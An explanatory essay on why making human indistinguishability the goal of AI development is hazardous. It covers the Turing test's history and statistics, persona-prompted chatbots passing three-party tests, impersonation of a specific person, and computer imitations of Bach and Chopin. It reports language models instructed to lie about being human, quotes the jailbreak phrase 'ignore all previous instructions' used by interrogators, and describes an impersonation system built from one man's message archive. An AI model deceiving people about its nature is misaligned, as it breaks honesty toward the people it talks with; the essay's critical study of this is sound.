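# The Hazards of Making Human Indistinguishability the Target of AI Development

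## What it means to be indistinguishable from a human

A machine's output is indistinguishable from a human's when a particular group of judges, under particular conditions, can do no better than guess which is which. The idea entered computing in 1950, when the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a guessing game between people and a computer as a substitute for the question "Can machines think?" Researchers have since run versions of the game on chatbots, computer-composed music, AI songs, poems and synthetic voices. Some developers have gone further and built systems in order to pass such tests. Critics object mainly to this, because a test that helps researchers learn about a system can stop being useful, or do harm, once developers make passing it the goal.

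### Turing's game and his forecast

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. Everyone communicates in typed messages so that voices don't reveal the answer. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, while the woman tries to help the interrogator, probably best by telling the truth. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. In the machine version, now called the Turing test or the imitation game, a judge converses by text and must say which partner is human.

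That question about deciding wrongly sets the criterion, which compares two error rates. If interrogators mix up the man and the woman in 40 games out of 100, a machine does well when they take it for the human in about 40 out of 100. Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited Turing's papers, complains in an introduction to this one that readers often misunderstand the man-woman game, which is part of the protocol for scoring the test.

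Turing believed that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. This was a guess about where the technology would stand around the year 2000, but people have used it as a pass mark. In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 33% of the judges in a competition, and some people claimed it had passed the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* explains that the percentage, the time and the number of exchanges are all adjustable in the test, and that Turing fixed them only in his prediction. He was more cautious about a game in which no questions were barred. In a 1952 radio discussion he said success at that was "at least 100 years" away, as the philosopher Diane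 Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

The choice of yardstick makes a large practical difference. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reports 37 games with a man and a woman and 37 with a machine, all without a time limit. Interrogators correctly told the man from the woman in only 16 games, or 43%. By that baseline, a machine has to fool its interrogators in more than half of its games, whereas a pass mark taken from Turing's forecast requires only 30%. The machine tested, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, is now an old model and fooled one of 37 interrogators. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists a third rule, that a machine passes if it does better than chance at convincing the interrogator. Scholars still dispute which of these rules Turing intended.

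### One partner, two partners, or a finished work

Tests of indistinguishability come in three set-ups, and a score from one does not carry over to another.

In a one-partner test, the judge talks to a single hidden player and says "human" or "machine". Turing described this version in the radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), with a jury in place of the lone interrogator. The machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury. Turing also saw that jurors who fear the embarrassment of being fooled may answer "machine" every time. They would then catch every machine but also misjudge every human, so the machine's score means little unless we know how often the same judges call real people human.

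Judges sometimes mistake real people for machines. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken dialogue, they took real speakers for human 86.7% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The best system in English reached 37.8%. If a later system reached 50%, judges could still tell it from real people fairly well. With equal numbers of human and machine speakers, they would be right about 68% of the time (the average of 86.7% and 50%), compared with 50% by guessing.

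In a side-by-side test, a judge talks to a human and a machine at the same time and must say which is the human, so picking the machine means judging the real person to be the machine. Judges guessing at random would pick the machine 50% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed a test of this kind in 2025.

The remaining set-up is the discrimination test, in which judges read or hear finished works and say which ones a machine made. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants read finished online discussions among several users and had to pick out the human one. Their success rate depended significantly on which language model had written the imitation. Chance level in such tests depends on the number of options. It is 50% when judges choose between two items and 25% when they look for one human work among four, so a score of 40% is below chance in the first case and above it in the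 second.

The judge in a discrimination test cannot ask follow-up questions. Turing imagined an interrogator asking the writer of a sonnet why it has "a summer's day" and not "a spring day". The witness replies that the alternative would not scan. Turing observed that examiners use this kind of questioning to find out whether someone understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". A machine that passes a discrimination test has shown that its work resembles human work, which is much weaker evidence about whatever produced the work than answers to follow-up questions would be.

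### Indistinguishable to whom?

Whether a chatbot or a synthetic voice is "indistinguishable from a human" depends on who judges it and under what conditions, as well as on the system itself. A change in any of the three can reverse the result.

The same chatbot can be nearly indistinguishable from a human to one kind of judge and easy to spot for another. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) shows this most clearly, because it compares different judges on the same conversations. It used 557 pairs of dialogues from side-by-side Turing tests, each pair with one human and one AI partner. The people who had held the conversations identified the human in 54.6% of the pairs. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 77.9%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that uses the statistical patterns of AI text, in 89.4%. The comparison is not quite even, since the people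 judged live, after five minutes, while the programs worked from transcripts. Newer programs may also have been trained on output from the older chatbots.

The ranking of judges also depends on the machine being judged. Claude Opus 4.6 identified ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that works by matching keywords, every time. GPTZero managed only 59%, presumably because it was trained on text from language models, which looks nothing like ELIZA's. But GPTZero did better than Claude when the chatbot had a persona prompt, an instruction to speak as a particular kind of person. Claude's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 59%, while GPTZero's hardly changed.

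Human judges' accuracy fell from 68.5% to 39.9% with the persona prompt. Guessing would have produced about 50%, so the judges were responding to a real difference but misinterpreting it. A finding that people could not pick out the machine can therefore mean either that there was no perceptible difference or that people perceived one and took it for a sign of humanity.

Two years before his 1950 paper, Turing wrote that how intelligent a thing seems depends as much on the observer's "state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) quotes the passage at length. Turing wanted average interrogators and later specified that they should not be experts about machines. That choice is defensible, but it could affect the result, so a claim of indistinguishability is incomplete unless it specifies the judges and the conditions.

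### What a failure to beat chance can show

Suppose 100 judges each make one choice between a human and a machine, and 55 choose correctly. The usual 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy is

0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100),

or about 45% to 65%. Since 50% lies inside the interval, the judges did not do significantly better than chance. But 60% lies inside it too, and judges who are right 60% of the time can tell the difference. The experiment was too small to separate the two possibilities. To report it as "listeners could not tell" is to treat missing evidence of a difference as evidence that there is none.

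The human judges in *Inverse Turing Bench* scored almost the same, 54.6%, but on 557 pairs. Their interval runs from about 50.4% to 58.7%, just above chance. The conclusion is the opposite because the sample is more than five times as large, so anyone who wants a null result can get one by recruiting few judges. The man-woman baseline also rests on a small sample. Temtsin and colleagues give an interval of 28% to 59% for their 16 correct answers in 37, and concede that on this analysis alone they cannot recommend their baseline over a plain 50%.

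To show that judges really are close to guessing takes an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first picks a margin, say 5 percentage points either side of 50%. The null hypothesis, in the definition given in R Documentation's *One sample proportion test for equivalence*, is that the true figure differs from the reference value by at least the margin, and the data have to overturn it. The formula in Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Proportion* gives the number of trials. If the true accuracy is exactly 50%, it reduces to

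n = 0.25 × ((1.645 + 1.282) / 0.05)² ≈ 857.

The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of falsely declaring equivalence, and the 1.282 to an 80% chance of detecting equivalence when it holds. For a 90% chance, the required sample size rises to 1,083. If the true accuracy is 52%, only three points of the margin remain, and the required sample size at least doubles. A test with a few dozen listeners can therefore catch a bad imitation but can't establish that an imitation is perfect.

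### The best possible judge

Even a large and careful study covers only the judges who took part. Statistics also supplies a ceiling for every judge, human or machine, including ones nobody has built yet. It depends on the total variation distance, a number from 0 to 1 for how far two probability distributions differ. To compute it, take the difference between the two probabilities for each possible outcome, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the sum. If a judge sees one item, which is equally likely to come from a human or from the machine, the best attainable accuracy is

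(1 + total variation distance) / 2.

For example, suppose messages differ only in whether they contain a typing error. Humans make one in 30% of their messages and the machine in 10%. The differences are 0.2 for messages with an error and 0.2 for messages without, so the distance is 0.2 and the ceiling is 60%. A judge reaches that ceiling by answering "human" on seeing an error and "machine" otherwise. This is right for 30% of the human messages and 90% of the machine's, which averages to 60%. No rule does better, because the judge has nothing else to go on. The best judge can only guess when the distance is 0 and is always right when it is 1.

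The highest accuracy a judge can achieve rises as the judge sees more messages. With ten independent messages from the same source, the best rule is to answer "human" if at least two contain an error, and this rule is right about 79% of the time. An imitation that passes as human for one message may therefore fail over a long correspondence. However, people do not seem to make much use of the extra text. *The Collective Turing Test* found no significant effect of conversation length on participants' accuracy, and Hager and colleagues found no simple relation between the two.

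The formula also lets us use any judge's accuracy to calculate a lower bound on the distance. When GPTZero classified the dialogues one at a time, half of them human, it was right 77.4% of the time, so the distance between the human and machine text must be at least about 0.55, give or take sampling error. The participants who scored close to chance on these conversations did not notice large differences between the machine text and human text.

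### Measure and target

A measure of how a system performs becomes a target when someone builds or trains the system to score well on it, as engineers do when they train a model directly on an imitation objective. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people target it.

Turing gives a small example in a sample dialogue, where the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing expected a machine programmed for the game to make mistakes on purpose, because its "deadly accuracy" would otherwise give it away. Engineers who use the game only as a measure can build a good calculator and add the pauses and mistakes just for the test, but if passing is their target, they are working toward slowness and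 error.

Turing considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble us if a machine can play the imitation game well. His reply is sound when the game is used as a measure, because success is evidence of thinking and failure proves nothing. But it doesn't address the problem that a developer who makes indistinguishability the target has a reason to remove every ability that humans lack.

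Gonçalves argues that Turing ruled out machines engineered specifically to pass his test, citing a 1951 lecture in which Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it grows into a form fixed in advance. That exclusion seems less firm given a 1952 discussion in which, IEEE Spectrum reports, Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". In practice, people did build programs for the test. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, drew programs whose designers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, aimed only to win the minor prize for the year's best entrant, not to pass the test. Hager and colleagues try to prevent people from building for their own benchmark in this way. They describe it as a continuing measure rather than a fixed target, and have withheld their detailed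 list of the cues that mislead judges.

Making indistinguishability the target also discourages honesty. The human in Turing's game is supposed to help the interrogator, so a machine that refused to lie about itself would lose as soon as the interrogator asked "Are you a machine?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a curious case of an intelligent machine failing for moral reasons. A developer whose goal is to pass the test would treat the refusal to lie as a defect and train the machine out of it.

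## A chatbot instructed to pass as a person

A developer no longer has to build a machine specially for the Turing test, because written instructions to an ordinary chatbot can be enough. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) told general-purpose language models to play a particular kind of young person and set each one against a real human. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person in 73% of its games.

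### The games

Jones and Bergen ran the games first with 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and then with 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, half as the interrogator and half as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes. Messages could be up to 300 characters long, and the software delayed the machine's replies according to their length. The median conversation was eight messages long. Interrogators then said which witness was human, how confident they were, and why. They knew from the start that one of the two was an AI, so the only deception was part of the game.

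All the language models received the same basic instruction: "Your goal is to convince the interrogator that you are a human." The prompt also supplied information a human participant would have, such as how the interface worked, recent news and, for the student games, which psychology courses were on offer. The persona prompt added instructions to act as a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after trying five prompts on seven models.

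Across 1,023 games, interrogators picked the machine as the human at these rates:

| System | Students | Prolific workers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

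Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a weak chatbot, to check whether the interrogators were paying attention. Interrogators picked it as the human in only 23% of games, so most of them were paying enough attention to recognize it.

GPT-4.5's win rate was well above 50% in both groups, so its result does not depend on showing that judges were only guessing. The result for Meta's LLaMa is harder to interpret because its overall win rate of 56% combines a rate significantly above chance among Prolific workers with 45% among students. The student figure comes from only 108 games, too few to tell whether the students were guessing or had modest skill at spotting the model.

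A score so far from 50% also means that the judges noticed a difference and misread it, so in that sense GPT-4.5 was not indistinguishable from a human. Jones and Bergen acknowledge this objection but reply that real people also differ in how human they seem to strangers, so a machine may count as successful if it seems more human than most people do.

### Longer games and newer models

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran a third study in which every game lasted fifteen minutes, with 205 Prolific workers and 396 games. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. GPT-5's result was only just significant after correction for multiple tests. In the five-minute games with Prolific workers, LLaMa had won 65% and ELIZA 27%, so the extra time may have helped the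 interrogators a little. But the participants were different, and LLaMa's drop is small enough to be due to chance.

Researchers have since tested newer models, though mostly in other set-ups. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a discrimination test, 1,920 people each made one judgment of GPT-5's finished answers against human ones, without holding a conversation. Hager and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.5 as judges of existing transcripts, and GPT-5.5 picked out the human dialogue in 76% of pairs. The evidence from live three-party games therefore comes from models released in 2024 and 2025. Newer models do not necessarily do better in these games. GPT-5 is newer and more capable than GPT-4.5 but won a smaller share of its games, although they were longer.

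### What the judges rewarded

Turing imagined an interrogator who asks about arithmetic, chess and poetry, but interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of Jones and Bergen's games. They made small talk about the witness's day or job in 61%, and asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences in 50% (a game could involve several strategies). Of the reasons they gave afterwards, the most common, at 27%, concerned the witness's writing style, such as "they had a typo". Another 23% concerned the flow of the conversation. Many interrogators could offer only a gut feeling.

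The persona prompt changed how GPT-4.5 presented itself without changing its knowledge, and its win rate doubled. Without the persona, GPT-4.5, one of the strongest models of early 2025, did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants.

Showing knowledge could even make a witness seem less human. Interrogators' verdicts tended to be accurate when they cited a witness's ignorance, as in "They didn't know something that any AI should know." To win, a model must therefore avoid showing knowledge of subjects most people know little about. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, which he thinks is not the kind of intelligence Turing had in mind. People who want a chatbot to answer a question would consider the same behavior a fault.

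The models also had to lie to win. Interrogators asked outright whether the witness was human in 19% of games. Jones and Bergen note that a model with no prompt would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting to being an AI. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones told the university, adding that they seem to be very good at it.

The most accurate interrogators typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message like "ignore all previous instructions" that can make a language model drop its instructions. These methods were rare, and Jones and Bergen are unsure whether the methods themselves helped or skillful interrogators happened to use them. Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least effective. Questions about experiences such as being in love probably did poorly because the models were trained on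 a great deal of writing about them. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use reliably improved accuracy.

Jones and Bergen argue that stylistic tricks can't explain the whole result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person. They conclude that a model can fail for superficial reasons but cannot succeed through such tricks alone. This is partly right, since GPT-4.5 also had to keep up a coherent conversation with someone who could say anything. But if the judge relies on superficial cues, the model may still win by showing more of them than the real person does. The human witnesses had no character to play, and Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched the model if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Giving both witnesses the persona would show how much of the 73% came from the instructions.

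### The same tactics in older chatbots

Designers of much weaker programs discovered the value of a well-chosen character decades ago. The chatbot Eugene Goostman posed as a Ukrainian boy, which excused gaps in its knowledge and its English. According to Coventry University's *Turing test transcripts reveal how chatbot 'Eugene' duped the judges*, it also answered questions with questions, changed the subject and made occasional spelling errors, which "add human credibility". When one judge said she was an actress and writer, the chatbot offered to read her books if they weren't too tedious. She objected, and it told her to calm down.

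Rudeness still helps a chatbot pass as a person. Some of Jones and Bergen's interrogators judged ELIZA, rather than a real person, to be the human because it seemed sarcastic or too rude to be an AI. Answering a question with a question seems to work less well than it once did, since interrogators who suspected a witness for that reason were usually right.

The Loebner Prize rewarded this kind of design every year. Gonçalves recounts that PC Therapist won the first three contests. Joseph Weintraub, a psychology graduate turned programmer, wrote it. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1993) studied the first contest and concluded that it had no clear purpose, that its design prevented any useful outcome, and that the technology was not ready for it. In 1995 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called on Hugh Loebner, the prize's founder, to "revoke his stupid prize". Language models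 have since made Shieber's complaint about the technology outdated. His complaint about purpose still applies, because a contest won by evasion and typing errors gives programmers a reason to improve both.

### Whose manner counts as human

Across all the systems, interrogators took the real person for the machine in 479 of the 1,023 games.

According to Jones and Bergen, interrogators make such mistakes because they cannot measure humanness directly. They can only judge which witness better fits their idea of a person, or departs further from their idea of an AI, and the results will change as those ideas do. A real person who is polite, well informed and careful about punctuation could easily lose to a machine instructed to be none of these things.

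Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025) point out in *I Hadn't Thought About That* that people have long compared autistic people to robots because of how they communicate. If developers treat one group's way of communicating as the human standard, people outside that group will seem less human. The researchers interviewed 16 people in the United States who design or build robots, chatbots and other human-like systems. One called text-only communication "overly robotic", although many autistic people prefer text because it is clearer and puts them under less social pressure. Another thought a bot would seem less human if it gave advice in a monotone. A third wanted a system to be "cute, perky, and friendly". Twelve of the 16 did not discuss how their work might affect other people's ideas of normal communication.

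Rizvi and colleagues counter this with the "double empathy problem", the idea that misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people run in both directions. Autistic people often get on well with one another, which suggests that they have different preferences rather than a missing skill. Earlier research also found that autistic people tend to prefer robots and chatbots that don't imitate humans, so making a machine more human-like can make it worse for those users.

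The interviews are evidence of what a small group of developers had in mind, not of how the resulting systems affect autistic people. They also don't apply neatly to the Turing test, where GPT-4.5 won while playing an introvert, nearly the opposite of perky and friendly. Jones and Bergen did not ask whether their participants were autistic, so nobody knows whether autistic witnesses lost more often. Researchers could easily find out by asking the human witnesses and reporting how often interrogators believed each group.

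People may also change themselves to meet the standard. In the preface to a dissertation, *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), Naba Rizvi, who led the interview study and is neurodivergent, describes deliberately using simpler language to sound more "human" and worries that an AI detector may flag the text anyway. This is one person's experience, but it runs against a hope that Jones and Bergen quote from Brian Christian, who was once a human witness in a Turing test contest. Christian imagined that people beaten by a machine would respond by becoming better friends, artists and teachers.

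### Would Turing have allowed the persona prompt?

The best-known attack on the test as a goal, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford's *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), predates all of these models. Hayes and Ford wrote that passing the test "is not a sensible goal for Artificial Intelligence" and that adherence to Turing's vision had become harmful to the field. As Gonçalves reports, they also found the test biased toward humans, because it demands human conversational skill, and circular, because it defines that skill only as passing the test. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* adds that if the test defines intelligence, it is all or nothing, so an engineer whose machine fails learns little about how close it came. Win rates like Jones and Bergen's give a graded score, but an engineer could raise GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73% without making it any more intelligent.

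Gonçalves defends Turing on historical grounds. Turing had been content to use chess as a test of machine intelligence until 1949, when the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi pressed him on whether machines could think. They dismissed chess because it follows fixed rules, and insisted on language. Gonçalves argues that the human standard was a concession to these critics within a thought experiment, and that Hayes and Ford were wrong to treat it as the design for a practical contest. He blames the contests on Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA and in 1966 described his experiment with it as a form of Turing's test. Gonçalves also attributes to Turing a rule against machines engineered to pass. Without that rule, a judge would be like a physicist who has to check for sabotage before each experiment.

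That is a good rule for a measurement, but the evidence that Turing held it is mixed. Gonçalves cites a sentence from the 1950 paper about a machine that learns by experience. Turing expected "human fallibility" to be "omitted in a rather natural way", without special "coaching". Gonçalves takes this to mean that teachers would leave human error out of the lessons and the machine would pick it up unaided, and he adds words in brackets to give the sentence that meaning. The deliberate arithmetical mistakes elsewhere in Turing's paper point the other way. Turing also wanted to exclude "men born in the usual manner" and people grown from a single cell, and he ended by admitting only digital computers. These restrictions concern what the machine is made of, not why someone built it.

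Suppose Gonçalves is right anyway. GPT-4.5 then seems partly eligible, because it learned language from text, much as Turing hoped, and OpenAI built it as a general-purpose model. But the persona prompt is plainly coaching, since Jones and Bergen selected it because it did best in trials. Without it, GPT-4.5 won only 28% of its games against students. It won 42% among Prolific workers, which was not significantly below chance in 76 games. Under Gonçalves's rule, the 73% win rate with the prompt does not count, and the remaining results fall short of a clear pass. Yet Gonçalves accepts that language models can now pass the test and credits this with two scientific discoveries, one of them that a machine can master language from patterns of use. That discovery may well be sound, but games that the rule disqualifies cannot support it.

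Jones and Bergen do not think prompting undermines their claim. They argue that every AI system needs some instructions, including ELIZA, whose behavior comes entirely from rules that a person wrote. They add that engineers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. The first argument is weaker than it looks, because the version without the persona also had instructions, including an explicit one to convince the interrogator. On Gonçalves's reading, such training would be worse than prompting, because Turing in 1951 called it cheating to arrange a machine's education to produce an intended form.

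Whether prompting matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the result. It doesn't matter to a person worried about fraud, because the instructed model can pass as human in a short chat, and Jones says that getting it to do so is relatively easy. But the prompt supplies the hard part, which is how to seem human, so it matters a great deal for a conclusion about intelligence. Jones and Bergen concede that the models could not easily work this out for themselves. Bergen told UC San Diego that they can appear human-like but may be less able to "figure out what it would take".

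Gonçalves disagrees with Hayes and Ford more about Turing than about what engineers should do. If the test is valid only for machines that nobody built to pass it, then passing it cannot be a sensible engineering goal, as Hayes and Ford said in their first sentence. However, Gonçalves separately defends imitation as an aim for AI, drawing on the history of automation.

### Impersonating one particular person

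A persona prompt describes a type of person, so strangers can't compare the chatbot with a real individual. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) devised a harder version in *Who are you?*, called the Personal Imitation Game. The machine imitates a specific person, and the interrogator is someone who knows that person. The interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with the real person (the target) and an impersonator, and must say which is which. They discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that the interrogator can't simply ask about shared memories.

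The researchers first tried the game without AI on ten groups of three friends. Interrogators identified the target in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57%, which is not distinguishable from guessing. Those who got it wrong were 72% confident on average.

They then built a system to imitate the paper's lead author. It drew on 434,085 messages from ten years of his conversations, a 2,400-word autobiography, a personality questionnaire and a description of his writing habits. Before each reply, the software searched the archive for the 50 passages most similar to the current chat and gave them, along with the other material, to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model Google has since retired. They did not train the model on the archive. Unlike Jones and Bergen's prompt, the prompt for this system did not mention an interrogator, a rival or winning.

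Twenty of the author's friends took part in pairs. They did not know that an AI was playing until the researchers told them at the end, so the deception was real, unlike in Jones and Bergen's games. In one round, the machine took the author's place and a friend tried to impersonate him. The interrogator picked the machine as the real author in 7 of 10 games. In a later round, the machine faced the author, and the friends correctly picked him in 13 of 20.

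Neither figure differs significantly from chance, but with so few games, only a large difference would. In ten games, only a score of 9 or 10 would have been significant at the usual 5% level. If the machine beat the author's friends 70% of the time, a study of this size would have only about a 15% chance of detecting it. If friends could pick the author over the machine in 65% of games, the chance of detecting that in twenty games would be about 25%. The results therefore can't establish that the machine was better than a friend, that it was worse than the author, or that friends couldn't tell it from him. Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge this and present the ordering as a hypothesis. They also give reasons to distrust a comparison between the two rounds: the topics differed, the friends had already read the machine's messages by the later round, and the author was answering two chats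 at once while each copy of the machine answered one.

The study was small, but an off-the-shelf model given one man's old messages can evidently chat with most of his friends for ten minutes without making them think of AI. When the researchers asked whether any player might have been an AI, 14 of the 20 friends reported no suspicion, although they had known the author for two to thirteen years. The researchers had no comparison group for that question, so it is unknown how often friends would suspect an AI when none was present.

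The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. Several noticed that the machine overdid the author's habits. It used too many emojis, repeated "Yo bruh" in the same format and wrote "let's gooooo" early in a conversation, although the author tends to use it at the end. It also failed to push back when a friend called it incompetent. One participant thought the player seemed to be trying to sound like the author "instead of participating in the actual story". The prompt may have caused some of this, since it included an instruction to stay on topic. It also included an instruction not to repeat messages, which evidently had little effect.

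This kind of exaggeration would be harder to catch in Jones and Bergen's games, because the players are strangers. They know that young people use slang, but not how much a particular young person uses. Wellyanto and colleagues cite another experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which current methods were far better at fooling strangers than acquaintances of the person imitated.

The author's archive also held conversations with 2,949 other people, who had not explicitly consented to this use. The researchers removed names, filtered out sensitive conversations and destroyed the processed messages when the study ended. These steps give those people some protection, but destroying the messages also means that nobody can run the same system again with enough judges to settle the result.

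## Computer music in the style of Bach and Mozart

Researchers usually test composing programs with discrimination tests, in which listeners try to tell a program's music from a human composer's. The best-known program tested this way is Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or Emmy, which the American composer David Cope began in 1981. Some audiences, including professional musicians, took its music for Bach's or Chopin's. Neural networks trained on Bach's hymn settings later did about as well with much larger groups of listeners. The networks' developers explicitly aimed to fool listeners, and researchers who study creativity in computers have argued at length about whether that was a good aim.

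### How Emmy composed

Emmy made new pieces out of fragments of old ones, an idea much older than computers. Mozart and Haydn wrote musical dice games, in which players throw dice to choose each measure of a short piece from a table. Cope's *Recombinant Music* (1991) describes a Mozart game with 16 measures and 11 options for each, which allows 11¹⁶, or about 46 quadrillion, different pieces.

These games work because the composer wrote every option to fit its possible neighbors. Mozart did not write his sonatas that way, so when Cope cut passages from two of them into single beats and shuffled the beats at random, he got "musical gibberish". Instead of using dice, Emmy searched for patterns, analyzed the harmony and followed a set of rules for putting the fragments back together.

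The program first looked for what Cope called signatures, patterns that recur in several works by the same composer. Composers vary their own phrases, so a search for exact repeats would miss many signatures. Emmy therefore converted melodies into intervals, counted in half steps, and accepted near matches. In one Mozart sonata, for example, the melody of the first measure moves by

0, −1, +1, +4, −3, +1

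and the melody of the second by

0, −1, +1, +3, −2, +1.

The two measures share fewer than half their pitches, but no interval differs by more than a half step, so they match if the program allows that much difference. Cope had to set the tolerance carefully, because a strict setting misses signatures and a loose one lets in patterns that have little to do with the composer. He found that signatures usually last at least two beats and occur near the ends of phrases. Emmy kept them whole and in their original positions.

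It then labeled each fragment of the remaining music by harmonic function, for example as tonic (the home chord) or dominant (the chord that leads back to it). A label could also include the fragment's place in the phrase and its type of accompaniment. To compose, Emmy took the sequence of labels from one of the original works and filled each slot with a fragment that had the same label, often from a different work. Finally, it moved notes up or down until the joins were about as smooth as those in the originals.

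The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in *Sounds Like Bach*, summarizes the method as "chop up; reassemble". He compares it to a jigsaw puzzle, where a piece must fit its neighbors and also belong in that part of the picture.

Cope did much of the work himself. He picked source pieces that resembled one another in key, meter and other ways, and for one Mozart-style movement he specified where phrases should repeat. People who judged Emmy's music were therefore also judging Mozart's phrases and Cope's choices.

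### Audiences that voted for Emmy

In October 1997, Steve Larson, who taught music theory at the University of Oregon, competed with Emmy at imitating Bach. Larson's wife, the pianist Winifred Kerner, played three pieces for an audience: one by Bach, one by Larson and one by Emmy. According to George Johnson's New York Times report, reposted as *Silicon Bach* (1998), the audience decided that Emmy's piece was the real Bach and that Larson's was the computer's. Larson said it was "very disconcerting" that a computer program could dupe people.

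This contest resembles Turing's original game more closely than most musical tests do, because Turing compared the machine with a man who was also pretending, and Larson was pretending to be Bach. But Johnson does not say how many people voted or how the votes split. With three pieces, Emmy's could have come first with little more than a third of the votes. The audience also heard only one piece of each kind, so a weak invention by Larson or an unusual one by Bach could have decided the result.

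Hofstadter, who presided over the contest, usually saw a different outcome in his own lectures. He played audiences a handful of short two-voice pieces, and about two thirds typically recognized the genuine Bach. Sophisticated listeners also made mistakes. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, he played two mazurkas (Polish dances), one by Chopin and one by Emmy, and nearly all the composition and music-theory faculty took Emmy's for the Chopin. Hofstadter recalled these results without giving counts, so they can show that experts are sometimes wrong but not how often.

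In 1992 Cope ran one of his tests with 2,000 visitors to a conference on artificial intelligence. He claimed "absolutely no scientific value" for it but thought that it showed "some stylistic validity", according to *Chapter 24. Meeting 24, Discussion*, MIT OpenCourseWare's notes for a 2010 course on computer-generated music.

Emmy did better in short pieces than in long ones. Hofstadter told Johnson that three seconds of its music sounded like Bach, but twenty or thirty seconds did not make sense and reminded him of random lines from a Keats sonnet. One would expect this of a program that keeps phrases intact but has less control over how a piece develops. Linda Burman-Hall, a pianist who performed Emmy's Mozart-style concerto, thought it imitated restrained composers such as Mozart better than unpredictable ones such as Beethoven.

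The audiences at these contests knew that one of the pieces came from a computer. Cope also played Emmy's music to people who did not know a computer had composed it. He told Johnson that these listeners were "obviously moved" and speculated about what the composer had meant, but would not admit to having been moved once he revealed the source. Unlike the voters, they were deceived, but Cope's account is the only evidence of how they reacted.

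Cope concluded that the meaning of music lies largely in the listener. Hofstadter concluded, more gloomily, that if a program could keep producing pieces that moved him as Chopin's did, then Chopin, or music, or the human mind must be "a lot shallower than I had ever thought". But that does not follow from Emmy's success, because Emmy worked with Chopin's own material. A listener moved by the fake mazurka may be responding to something Chopin felt and wrote down. Cope (1999) makes a similar point in *Facing the Music*, where he says that humans composed all the music in the program's database.

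### DeepBach and BachBot

By 2016, researchers could leave much of the analysis to neural networks. Two teams used Bach's chorales, short hymn settings for soprano, alto, tenor and bass. Bach usually took a familiar hymn tune as the soprano part and composed the three lower voices.

*DeepBach* (Hadjeres, Pachet and Nielsen, 2016) trains a network on 352 chorales and transposed copies of them, 2,503 in total, to predict a single note from the notes up to four beats before and after it. To harmonize a tune, DeepBach fills the lower voices with random notes, then repeatedly picks one of these notes at random and replaces it with one that is likely there according to the network. A user can hold any notes, rhythms or cadences fixed, which makes the program useful for composing as well as for imitation.

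In the listening test, 1,272 people heard 12-second extracts one at a time and answered "Bach" or "Computer". The researchers used 100 melody extracts, each with four harmonizations: Bach's, DeepBach's, and those of two simpler models. Listeners attributed about half of DeepBach's extracts to Bach.

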